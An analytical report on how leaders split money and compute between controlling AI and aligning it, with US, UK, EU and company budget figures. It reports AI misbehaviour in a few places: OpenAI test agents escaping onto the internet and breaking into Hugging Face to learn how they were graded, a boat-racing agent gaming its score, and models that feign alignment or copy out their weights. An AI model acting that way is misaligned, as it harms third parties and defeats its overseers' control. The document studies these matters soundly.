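# How leaders divide their effort between controlling AI and aligning it

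## Controlling AI and aligning it as two aims

Artificial intelligence (AI) helps whoever holds it do things from writing software to planning military operations, so governments and companies compete to own the best systems and decide what those systems do. They also face an engineering problem, because developers train advanced AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, and the trained systems sometimes behave in ways that none of their makers wanted. Ministers and chief executives have limited money, skilled staff, computing power and attention to divide between winning the competition and solving the engineering problem. An observer can often learn more about leaders' priorities from how they divide these resources than from their speeches.

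*Strategic control* is what a government or company does to make AI serve its own interests, by owning it, directing its use, shaping its outputs or denying it to rivals. The United States government exercises strategic control when it limits the sale of advanced AI chips abroad. These limits leave some foreign developers with fewer chips for building AI systems, but they don't make any AI system behave better.

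*Technical alignment* is research and engineering to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. In an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself) whose developers trained it on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to score points by circling one area indefinitely and hitting the same targets, and it never finished the race. Working out how to train the agent to race is alignment work, and that work is the same whoever owns the agent.

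The word "control" can mislead here, because researchers who write about "AI control" usually mean containing a model that may be misaligned, which has little to do with who owns the system or whom it serves. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay of September 2026, separates alignment, which changes the AI system itself, from AI control, which works from outside the system. Examples of AI control include cutting an agent off from the internet, or watching what it does and stopping it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a list of research priorities, likewise has a chapter on control separate from the one on building trustworthy systems. AI control in this sense is part of *safety work*, the broad category that companies and governments report, which includes alignment, testing, misuse prevention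 and monitoring.

### Four combinations

A system can be aligned or not, and it can be in a given leader's hands or someone else's. An example in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* can be stretched slightly to cover all four cases. A dictator gives an AI general command of the army. If the general invades a neighbouring country because the dictator wanted the territory, the AI has not "gone rogue", in Carlsmith's phrase, however bad the invasion is. If it ignores the dictator's instructions or refuses to give the army back, it has gone rogue.

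| | The leader holds the system | A rival holds the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The leader's AI general carries out the leader's orders | The rival's AI general carries out the rival's orders, perhaps against the leader |
| **Misaligned** | The leader's AI general ignores the leader | The rival's AI general ignores the rival, and nobody commands it |

Leaders pursue strategic control to get out of the right-hand column and alignment to get out of the bottom row. Achieving one does not settle whether they will achieve the other.

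The bottom left-hand cell is not hypothetical. In July 2026 hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how the test was grading them. OpenAI owned the agents and ran the test. By OpenAI's own account the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". Ownership was complete and did not help. (For Hugging Face the same event belongs in the bottom right-hand cell: the system was somebody else's, and it was not doing what that somebody wanted either.)

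Real cases don't always fit the table neatly, because alignment and possession both come in degrees. A government that rents a model from a company, for example, possesses it only in part. It can also be unclear whose intentions count. Carlsmith calls a system rogue when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, and Narayanan and Kapoor define misalignment as acting against the intent of "its developer or user". Neither definition settles how to classify a model when its user and developer disagree. A ministry might ask a rented model for something the developer trained it to refuse. If alignment means pursuing the developer's goals, the model is aligned, but the ministry lacks strategic control over it.

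### Where the aims meet and where they part

A leader who cares only about power still has a reason to pay for alignment, because an owner cannot direct a system that does not obey. Carlsmith thinks the basic incentive to avoid losing control of AI applies to most actors, including ones who start out reckless. Spending on alignment therefore does not show that a leader has put the public's safety ahead of their own advantage, since it also serves that advantage, up to a point.

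The two aims differ over the purposes the AI serves. On Carlsmith's definition, someone has solved the alignment problem if they have built AI far more capable than any human expert, can safely get its main abilities to work, and have avoided a takeover by rogue systems. A totalitarian regime could meet that standard and then use the AI for terrible things. People who doubt the idea of rogue AI can share this worry. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* gives little credence to AI acting on its own motives, but accepts that governments and criminals can use AI to do harm, and that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

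The two aims also conflict over speed. Being early helps a government or company to win control, but moving faster leaves less time for alignment research. Carlsmith uses the common term "alignment tax" for the extra time and resources that safety requires. The broader term *safety tax* covers any speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. How large a tax a developer can accept depends on the competition. At a minimum, Carlsmith wants the tax to be low enough, given the actual rivals, that nobody loses control. He accepts that a careful developer might solve the problem and still be too late, because a less careful one has already let a rogue system loose or holds too large a share of the power. Economists and others have built mathematical models of this trade-off.

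### Karnofsky's two frames

Holden Karnofsky (2021) gave the two pulls names that are still in use, in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He was writing about AI that could automate scientific and technological progress, and the explosion of new technology that might follow.

In the "competition" frame, the main concern is who develops advanced AI first. The government of the country where it appears and the people running the leading companies could make many of the crucial decisions about what follows. Someone who thinks this way might push for more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or try to speed up a laboratory whose leaders seem wise.

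The "caution" frame emphasizes how and when the transition happens. Karnofsky ranks misaligned AI that pursues its own objectives as the worst transition, followed by a world in which rival coalitions already have the advanced technology and race to outgrow or attack one another. Negotiated limits between countries would be better, and the best transition would involve enough coordination to put off any irreversible step while people work out what they want. This frame favors building trust between the major powers, discouraging governments and investors from pouring money into AI research, and getting laboratories to think harder before they publish or scale up. Several of these actions look harmful in the "competition" frame, and some actions favored in that frame look harmful in this one.

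Karnofsky feared that people would overrate competition for reasons that have little to do with its merits. He thought that beating the bad guys is more stirring than avoiding an impersonal disaster, and that people are too sure who the good guys are. He also thought that speeding up one's own side is exciting and pays well, while misaligned AI sounds like science fiction. These guesses about psychology are plausible, but he offered no data for them. He said he put serious weight on both frames and did not know which was more important.

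How leaders should divide their effort between competing to control AI and aligning it depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. If it is very hard, rushing raises the chance of the worst outcome, and caution should dominate. If it is easy, whoever builds advanced AI will probably be able to use it, so the main question is who builds it. Karnofsky cites an informal 2021 survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, in which some respondents put the chance that alignment failures drastically damage the future below 5% and others put it above 95%. The group was small and self-selected, and the numbers have surely changed since. Still, a leader who puts much of their effort into competing may hold a view of alignment's difficulty that some specialists held.

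The caution and competition frames do not correspond exactly to alignment and strategic control. Caution covers diplomacy and the pace of development as well as alignment research. Competition, as Karnofsky describes it, is an argument about which winner would be best for the world, but a company can pursue market share without making that argument. He also notes that someone in the caution frame might want one country to hurry now, to build a lead big enough that it can slow down later and work on alignment. Haste alone therefore cannot disprove a leader's claim to be hurrying for that reason, and what the leader does once ahead is better evidence.

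### The "normal technology" view

The discussion so far assumes that alignment is important enough that neglecting it is a fault. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute this in their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat AI as a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, that people can stay in control of without "drastic policy interventions or technical breakthroughs".

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the premise that growing capability may give AI systems more power, which may lead to humans losing control. People who fear superintelligence think that nobody can stop a sufficiently capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure that it will be benign when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the system from gaining power in the first place. They borrow methods from older fields of engineering, such as giving software only the access that its task requires,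 circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, audits, and designs that let people reverse what the system has done. They expect ordinary caution to prevent much of the remaining risk, because a robot that steals when its owner sends it out for paperclips will not get a more responsible job. They see a system that only pretends to be aligned as an engineering problem to handle during development and use.

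Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the risk may be zero and that research can help to find out. They think it resembles the risk from an asteroid. Early in 2025, astronomers gave one roughly a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but the true chance was either zero or 100%, and more measurement would settle which. A leader who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably spend little on alignment.

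The argument still requires leaders to put the money into monitoring, secure infrastructure and defences against attack instead, so a leader who neglects all of these cannot appeal to it. It also doesn't favour strategic control. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that confine powerful AI to a few hands, and the systemic risks they take most seriously "arise from people and organizations using AI to advance their own interests". They explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis, so it is of limited use to a defence ministry.

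After the Hugging Face break-in, AI as Normal Technology conceded that the original essay had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. The newsletter says known methods would have prevented the incident, but that AI control "is not a solved problem" and will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in it. It still holds that an extra dollar probably does more good in AI control than in alignment. The updated view therefore supports a larger safety budget, with a small share going to alignment.

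AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to the 2025 essay, disputes both that control without alignment is enough and that "speculative" risks deserve low priority. Opinion in the wider field leans towards more safety research. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, in which 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. But "safety research" is broader than alignment, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who want more money for research on risks, might well have agreed.

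The disagreement is about whether outside restraints can keep pace with what AI systems can do, which no one knows yet. A low alignment figure is therefore evidence of a leader's priorities, but it is evidence of negligence only when combined with a view about how hard alignment is.

### A rule for sorting the evidence

Comparing the aims first requires sorting each budget line, law or project into one of four groups, based on what it does rather than the label in its announcement.

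- **Strategic control**, if it settles who owns, directs or goes without an AI system, or whose interests the outputs serve.
- **Technical alignment**, if it makes systems more reliable at pursuing the goals their developers intend, or finds out how to.
- **Other safety work**, if it detects, contains or limits harm and leaves the system's goals as they were.
- **Unclear**, if more than one of these fits and no document divides the money between them.

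| Item | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on AI chips | Strategic control | They deny rivals the means to train AI |
| Military contract for an AI system | Strategic control | The buyer gets to direct its use |
| Rules on the political content of answers | Strategic control | They fit outputs to the rule-maker's interests |
| Interpretability research (studying how a model reasons internally) | Technical alignment | Developers can check which goals the model pursues |
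| Tests of a model's hacking ability | Other safety work | They measure a danger and leave the model's goals alone |
| Monitoring of agents at work | Other safety work | It catches bad behaviour that training did not remove |
| Protection of model weights | Unclear | The same lock serves several purposes |
| Training a model to follow instructions | Unclear | The same training serves several purposes |

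This report classes export controls as denial because that is mainly what they do. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan observed in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that countries routinely restrict sensitive exports to keep a lead in innovation, and judged the controls far less effective at keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Officials may still justify the controls on safety grounds, and the 2025 essay groups them with policies meant to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities.

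A military contract may include tests of whether the system works reliably. These tests count as other safety work only if the contract prices them separately. A hacking test that would otherwise count as safety work counts as strategic control if an intelligence agency runs it because it wants to use the model as a weapon, even though the test itself is the same.

Political content rules are hard to classify as control or alignment because developers may enforce them with alignment techniques. A model that reliably avoids a subject its developer wants it to avoid is, by definition, aligned on that subject. Separating the method from the choice of goal resolves the difficulty. Research on making a model follow any instruction dependably is alignment, while choosing the instruction to protect a ruling party or a company's reputation is strategic control.

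Model weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. Securing them keeps out rival states and ordinary thieves. It can also stop a misaligned model from sending a copy of itself elsewhere. Unless the owner has said which purpose the spending serves, it is unclear whether to count it as spending on controlling AI.

Company safety plans usually need to be split between alignment and other safety work. After the July incident, OpenAI organised its response around "four core pillars": security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Only the alignment pillar counts as alignment, and counting the whole plan would badly overstate the total. OpenAI is also putting extra computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning. It says the purpose is to intervene faster on "misaligned behavior", but monitoring catches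 the behaviour without changing the model, so it counts as other safety work.

The training that makes a product useful is the hardest to assign to one aim. After its first round of training, a model predicts text but is a poor assistant. Developers then train it further, often by having people rate its answers and adjusting the model towards the answers that people prefer. Karnofsky lists training on human feedback among his examples of alignment research, since it teaches a system preferences that are hard to write down. The same training makes the product sell, and AI as Normal Technology calls alignment "pivotal for the commercial success of AI so far". It also makes the model more useful to its owner, because the model does as it is told. Developers pay for all of this in a single training run.

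Counting all the money spent on training chatbots to be obedient as alignment spending would make almost any company with a popular chatbot look devoted to the problem. Counting none of it would also be wrong, because obedience is still obedience when customers pay for it, and someone who holds the normal technology view would say that the market is doing what it should. A workable test is whether the company would have done the training anyway for its customers. Work beyond that counts as alignment, such as training out a deception that no customer would notice, or delaying a release to fix it. The delay is a safety tax that an outsider can sometimes observe. It is unclear whether the rest counts, so an honest estimate gives alignment's share both with and without it. For some companies, the two figures may differ enough to change the verdict.

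## How to count what governments spend

Governments don't report spending on alignment and strategic control separately, so an observer who wants to compare them has to choose the budget lines, sort them with the rule above, separate money a government has committed from money it might spend one day, and then divide one total by the other. The United States is a good country to practise on because its agencies publish a lot of detail and the same programme can appear there with several very different dollar figures.

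### Choosing the lines

The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual White House report to Congress on federal computing research, is the place to start for research spending. It gives a core figure for programmes that are mainly about AI and a cross-cutting figure for the AI part of programmes that are mainly about something else, such as robotics or medical data. For fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, the core estimate is $2,357 million and the cross-cutting estimate is $1,834 million. About $855 million of the combined total belongs to the Pentagon, including its research agency DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), which leaves roughly $3.34 billion for non-defence AI research.

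*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, a note from the Washington think tank CSIS, rounds the figure to $3.3 billion and compares it with the $16 billion that a national commission had recommended for the same year. The website of NITRD, the federal programme that collects the numbers, lists $3,316.1 million for fiscal 2025. That also rounds to $3.3 billion, but it is the amount the president requested before the year began. The council's estimate is better to quote because it is based on what Congress then enacted.

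Very little of the $3.3 billion is obviously about safety. The National Institutes of Health account for $1.26 billion of it, much of that for analysing large sets of medical data, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) accounts for another $890 million. One of the council's six focus areas for AI research, security and resilience, includes work on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", which is alignment or close to it. The council gives no dollar figure for any of the six areas.

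Any spending on alignment or assurance (evidence that a system will behave as intended) at DARPA or the NSF is therefore included in a larger total. In fiscal 2025 the core AI figure was $324 million at DARPA and $549 million at the NSF. It is worth checking the two agencies' programme and grant descriptions one by one, because each 1% of the combined budget that turned out to be for alignment would add $8.7 million to the count.

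That is nearly as much as the whole allocation of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal unit that tests AI models. CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes Congress's instructions for fiscal 2026 funding, which provide at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million through CAISI. Members of Congress repeated both figures in the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) and asked for full funding the following year. The slides in NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) list a starting figure of $11.0 million for CAISI and a planned increase to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. Over the same period, the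 requested budget for NIST's laboratories as a whole falls from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

Contracts are a useful source for counting spending on strategic control. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Brookings Institution, 2026) found 1,743 new federal contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and had "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. The Defense Department had 1,319 of these, about three-quarters, followed by the Department of Health and Human Services with 134 and NASA with 71. The Defense Department's share of the contracts' total potential value was about 99%.

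A keyword search misses an AI contract whose description mentions only "autonomy", and it includes contracts that mention AI in passing. Growth rates are less dependable than the number of contracts. Denford and colleagues say that the potential value of the Pentagon's contracts rose 1,605% from their previous count, but their totals, $4.3 billion and $90.7 billion, imply about 2,000%. The two counts also cover periods of different lengths, about 20 months and about 30 months.

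The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, makes its latest request in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). It wants $102.5 billion for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy": $53.6 billion for drones, $46.0 billion for AI computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details it keeps secret, and $0.5 billion for projects that speed up its use of AI.

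Press reports of the same request give other totals. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives a much larger drone figure than $53.6 billion. Most of the difference is in what gets counted, since the official briefing, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), lists another $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems. On computing, DefenseScoop reported a request of close to $30 billion for AI supercomputers and the facilities to run them, while Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure* found $4.2 billion in the procurement accounts. The $4.2 billion is part of the $46.0 billion, and the supercomputer request probably overlaps with that total too. Adding up the headline figures would count some of the money two or three times,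 which is the main reason to work from the official tables.

### Sorting them

Computing infrastructure for the armed forces counts as strategic control, like other military purchases of AI. The drone money is harder to classify, since much of it does not buy AI. It includes $13.5 billion for logistics such as leased sites and containers, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, and $16.9 billion for uncrewed vehicles. The line that plainly concerns AI is $4.5 billion for "Collaborative Autonomy", the software and control layers that let machines operate together. A narrow count of AI would include only that line from the drone programme, reducing the total from $102.5 billion to $53.4 billion.

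Part of the $4.5 billion may even pay for alignment work. The department says it will develop and test "intent-based tasking", which presumably means that a commander states a goal and the machines work out how to meet it. Getting a machine to do that dependably is an alignment problem, even when the goal is to destroy something. No public document shows how much of the money goes to this work. The simplest course is to count all of it as control, then check how much the answer changes if some is counted as alignment instead.

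CAISI is the budget line that people are most likely to put in the wrong category. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists CAISI's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, shaping the international environment to favour American AI, tracking the competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Secure deployment is other safety work. Tracking China and promoting American AI abroad are strategic control, and nothing on the list is clearly alignment. NIST also justifies the planned $17 million increase by citing the global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". This wording also suggests strategic control, but it is weaker evidence than the focus areas because officials may choose such words to please whoever approves the budget.

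Civilian research, too, should be classified by what it funds rather than by its stated aim. The council says that federal AI research should help to achieve "U.S. global dominance in AI", and classifying by that aim would count all $3.3 billion as strategic control. But a grant for analysing medical data does not determine who owns or directs an AI system, and it isn't safety work either, so it is left out of the ratio. Most of the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that is offering $293 million to apply AI to science, is left out for the same reason. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) reports that the official in charge presents the programme as a contest with China, but the money is for laboratories, universities and companies working on problems such as biotechnology and nuclear energy.

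Money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the limits on chip exports, belongs under strategic control. ARI, an advocacy group, reported a major increase for the bureau in the same bill that raised NIST's funding. The bureau polices other exports too, so only the part of its funding that concerns AI should count.

### Separating commitments from requests and ceilings

A budget figure can come from any of several stages, and using the wrong stage usually causes a larger error than putting a budget line in the wrong category.

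| Stage | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Officials have asked Congress for the money | $102.5 billion for Pentagon technology and autonomy, fiscal 2027 |
| Authorisation | Congress permits a level of funding but does not provide it | A draft bill allowing CAISI $100 million a year |
| Appropriation | Congress has provided the money | Up to $10 million for CAISI, fiscal 2026 |
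| Obligation | The government has bound itself to pay | $7.2 billion in AI contracts since September 2023 |
| Contract ceiling | The most that the contracts could be worth | $91.8 billion for the same contracts |

The last two rows describe the same 1,743 contracts. The government has committed to pay less than 8% of their ceiling, which is the most they could be worth. Most of that ceiling is in contracts that price each order separately, which commit the government to little until it orders something. Using the ceiling to measure the government's commitment would make it look almost 13 times as large as it is.

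The example of an authorisation comes from *Bipartisan Bill Would Lock In $100M/Year for Federal AI Standards Body*, an account of a House discussion draft by the software firm Tech Jack Solutions. The title overstates what the draft would do, because even if it became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

Requests are weak evidence of spending, and the Pentagon's is weaker than most. The whole $102.5 billion is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants Congress to pass separately from the ordinary budget. *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026) notes that this route would avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calls the reliance on this route a bet. The request is still good evidence of what the Pentagon's leaders want,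 since it would raise the drone office's funding from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 to $54.6 billion, or about 240 times as much, in one year, by Bloomberg Government's figures.

The previous year's request, for fiscal 2026, also depended on uncertain funding. The Congressional Research Service explains that defence research would rise 23% if $37.1 billion of supplemental money arrived and fall 18% if it did not. According to the service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, the final law largely matched the request for defence research, and Congress gave all five agencies in that study more than the president had asked for.

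The NSF shows how a request can mislead in the other direction. The council's tables show its AI research falling 42%, from $890 million in fiscal 2025 to $517 million in fiscal 2026, but the second figure is only the request. Liu reports that the NSF as a whole got about $8.8 billion in both years, so its AI research probably wasn't cut that much. The president's request for fiscal 2027 would cut the whole agency to $4.0 billion.

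### A worked ratio for the United States

Obligations are the best available measure of strategic control because they are commitments. The $7.2 billion in obligations covers about two and a half years, or $2.9 billion a year. Civilian agencies account for some of this, but their contracts could be worth only about $1.1 billion in total. The Pentagon's share must therefore be at least $6.1 billion, or $2.4 billion a year.

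If all of CAISI's $10 million counts as alignment spending, which is a generous assumption, the ratio of alignment to strategic control spending is 1 to 290. The table shows how the ratio changes when doubtful budget lines are classified differently.

| What the count includes | Alignment | Strategic control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI as alignment, all AI contracts as control | $10m | $2.9bn | 1 to 290 |
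| The same, with defence AI research added to control | $10m | $3.75bn | 1 to 375 |
| CAISI taken out of alignment | None documented | $2.9bn | None |
| All of NIST's AI research as alignment | $55m | $2.9bn | 1 to 53 |
| The same, plus a tenth of core AI research at DARPA and the NSF | $142m | $2.9bn | 1 to 20 |
| A sixth of all core federal AI research as alignment, the Pentagon's minimum as control | $393m | $2.4bn | 1 to 6 |

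The one-tenth in the fifth row is a guess. The one-sixth in the last row is based on treating the council's six focus areas as equal in size and counting all of security and resilience as alignment. It is almost certainly too high, because that area also covers cyberattacks and leaked data. The second row may count some research contracts twice. The NIST figures are for fiscal 2026 and the research figures for fiscal 2025, but this hardly matters when the results differ by a factor of 60.

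The ratio of alignment to strategic control spending therefore ranges from 1:375 to 1:6, though a strict reader would find no documented alignment money at all. Strategic control gets more money in every row of the table. To reverse the order, alignment would need more than $2.4 billion, which is nearly three-quarters of all non-defence AI research spending, and medical research alone takes up 38% of that spending. The order is therefore reliable, but any single multiple mostly reflects how the person quoting it sorted the spending. The true figure for strategic control is also higher than the table shows, because the contracts leave out secret programmes and the enforcement of export controls.

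The requests for fiscal 2027 would widen the gap. CAISI's planned $28 million is about 1/1,900 of the $53.4 billion in the narrow count of Pentagon AI, and about 1/3,700 of the $102.5 billion in the broad count. It is unclear how to count the $4.5 billion for Collaborative Autonomy. If a twentieth of it went to research on making machines follow their commanders' intent, alignment spending would rise ninefold to $253 million, or about 1/210 of the narrow count. Most of that alignment research would be military.

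### The United Kingdom, the European Union and smaller funders

Britain has a fund specifically for alignment research, which the American accounts lack. The fund is called the Alignment Project, and the AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs it. According to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a February 2026 release from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, the fund has over £27 million and made its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

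OpenAI is contributing £5.6 million of this money. The remaining £21.4 million or so comes from the government and other backers, including Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funds. The department doesn't say how much each gave, so the government's share could be a good deal smaller than £21.4 million. The total is also a fund to draw on over time, with a second round of grants due to open in summer 2026, so it shouldn't be counted as one year's spending. It is still larger than CAISI's allocation for fiscal 2026, although the UK's economy is much smaller than that of the US.

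The institute's own budget should be listed separately, with any money for testing models counted as other safety work. A British ratio would also need the Ministry of Defence's spending on AI. Dividing the Alignment Project's funding by the whole defence budget would give a dramatic but misleading number, because that budget also covers things like soldiers' pay and submarines.

Canada and Australia also support the Alignment Project, through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research and the Australian AI Safety Institute. The department names both but gives no amounts. If Canadian or Australian accounts show an amount, anyone counting the spending should credit it to that country and subtract it from the British total to avoid counting it twice. Two British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also back the project, and their contributions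 could appear twice within Britain's accounts.

The European Union plans its budget in seven-year frameworks, and each year's budget sets separate limits for commitments (what the EU may agree to spend) and payments (what it may pay out). Commitments are the figures to compare with American obligations. If an announcement covers several years or includes hoped-for private investment, anyone using it has to work out the public commitments for a single year. Defence is a larger problem because member states pay for nearly all of Europe's armed forces, so a ratio based on the EU budget alone would make the EU look better for reasons unrelated to anyone's priorities. A fair comparison with Washington would add the member states' military spending on AI.

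### Does a lopsided budget show a mistaken belief?

Lee argues in *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, that a government's spending on a risk shows how large it believes the risk is. Lee puts American military spending at about $800 billion and spending on AI safety at about $0.1 billion, which is 8,000 times less. By this reasoning, the government must believe that AI risk is 8,000 times smaller than military risk.

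Lee then works out how small a risk from AI that belief implies. If the military threats to a country like the United States are no worse than an 8% chance, by 2100, of a catastrophe that kills one person in ten, dividing by 8,000 puts the chance of an equally bad catastrophe from AI at 0.001% at most. In the surveys Lee cites, the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) puts the chance at 2.1%, the public at 5%, and AI experts at between 5% and 12%. To put the risk below 0.001%, a policymaker has to be more than 99.95% sure that the experts are wrong, because even a 0.05% chance of accepting a 2% estimate after more study implies a risk of at least 0.001% (0.05% of 2%).

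These numbers are rough. Lee compares a low estimate of worldwide AI safety funding, $0.1 billion, with spending on one country's armed forces. Using the $10 million that Lee gives for the American AI Safety Institute instead would make the ratio 80,000 to 1. Lee is also comparing spending on two dangers, while the table above compares two uses of AI money, and most military spending has nothing to do with AI.

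Several people who commented on the letter attacked the step from budgets to beliefs. One replied that the government need only believe that military spending does more for its goals, and that what counts is the change that extra spending makes. A little algebra shows how far this objection goes. Let R be the size of a risk, S the spending on it, and e the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The next dollar then reduces the risk by e × R ÷ S. A government that wants the greatest total reduction keeps moving money until the next dollar does equal good in both places, which gives

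military spending ÷ AI safety spending = (military e ÷ AI e) × (military risk ÷ AI risk).

If e is the same for both, Lee's rule follows exactly, and Lee assumes in a footnote that the two are similar. If they differ, an 8,000-fold gap in spending can be sensible even when the risks are close, but the difference has to be enormous. In Lee's example, a 10% budget increase cuts military risk by 10% and AI risk by only 0.1%, which makes e a hundred times smaller for AI. The budgets would then imply an AI risk of 0.1%, about a twentieth of the 2.1% that the superforecasters expect. For the budgets to make sense at 2.1%, e would have to be about 2,100 times smaller for AI. Somebody who thinks alignment research is nearly hopeless, or who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for other defences, could believe that.

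The same commenter pointed out that military budgets benefit constituents and preserve the status quo, so they can grow even if nobody has a view about relative risk. Lee accepted much of this. The point weakens the letter as an argument about what politicians believe, but it weakens the ratio less as evidence of priorities, because a legislature that funds whatever is easiest to agree on is still prioritizing it.

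Another commenter asked what the money would buy. Military planners can order more of what they already have, but nobody has a comparable list of purchases for AI safety, and "concrete plans translate into a budget." Lee admitted not knowing, but suggested better security at AI companies, expensive alignment methods that companies have not adopted, research grants, public education, and a reserve to compensate people if governments had to shut AI systems down suddenly. Only the alignment methods and some of the grants would count as alignment under the sorting rule. Lee also argued that an army facing a weapon it could not yet counter would keep spending to look for a defence. That is a fair reply to someone who would give up, but a finance ministry could not use it to decide how much to spend next year.

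If the Alignment Project's first 60 projects used up its whole £27 million, they would average £450,000 each. A budget of £1 billion would pay for more than 2,200 projects of that size, and a young field could not staff them quickly. Governments could spend some of the money sooner on computing power, since buying it takes less time than training researchers. The field's limited capacity is a good reason to raise spending over several years instead of all at once, but it doesn't justify spending nothing visible, since Britain found 60 projects worth funding in a first round of grants.

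Budget increases are the relevant measure if the next dollar is what matters. For fiscal 2027, the American administration wants to add $17 million to CAISI and about $54.4 billion to the Pentagon's drone office.

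## How to count what companies spend

AI companies don't publish budgets that list safety beside everything else, so outsiders have to estimate the split. They can count computing power, money, staff and published research, but none of these is good enough to use alone.

The comparison also changes a little for companies. A government that wants strategic control of AI usually has to buy systems or block other people's, but a company owns whatever it trains. A company's nearest equivalent to spending on strategic control is *capability research*, work that makes AI systems more powerful. The two match only loosely, because capability research also produces things that customers want. It is still the category to use, because it appears in the only detailed figures a company has released.

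### Computing power

AI companies train and run their models on specialised chips in data centres, and the industry calls this computing power "compute". *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has told investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity. When the company uses an hour of chip time for a safety experiment, it therefore gives up a sale or some progress on its next model, so its use of compute is good evidence of its priorities.

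The best figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Gan points out that the estimate relies on best-effort labels. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic counted work as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally, and called the figures conservative for that reason.

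Anthropic released a second figure, 12%, but journalists give conflicting accounts of what it measures. Soni, writing for Reuters, reports that safety took 12% of the compute for research carried out by AI. Infobae and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* read it the same way. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says that AI-driven research made up 12% of all research compute, in which case the figure would not measure safety work at all. Ghaffary's Bloomberg story, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that between 6% and 12% of computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. That fits Soni's version, though "monitoring" is too narrow a term for work that includes alignment.

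Soni's reading is very probably right, because three outlets share it, Bloomberg's numbers fit it, and only EconoTimes reports a different version. If AI-run research is part of the same total, it can't have used more than half of the R&D compute, because safety's 12% share of it would then exceed 6% of the total. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining research would be 4%. The figure to quote for the company is 6%, because 12% describes only part of its research.

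As a measure of alignment work, the 6% is too high in one respect, because it includes evaluations, which the sorting rule puts under other safety work. It is probably too low in another, because it leaves out much of the training that makes a model both more obedient and more useful to customers. That training tends to advance safety and capability together, and Anthropic counts work split evenly between the two as capability.

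Measuring by compute also gives little weight to research that needs few chips. Infobae reports Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually takes less compute than training a very large model. Ten people working out how a model might deceive its testers could use almost no compute. Eight days is also a short sample, since a big training run that started or finished in that time could change the share even if nobody's priorities had changed.

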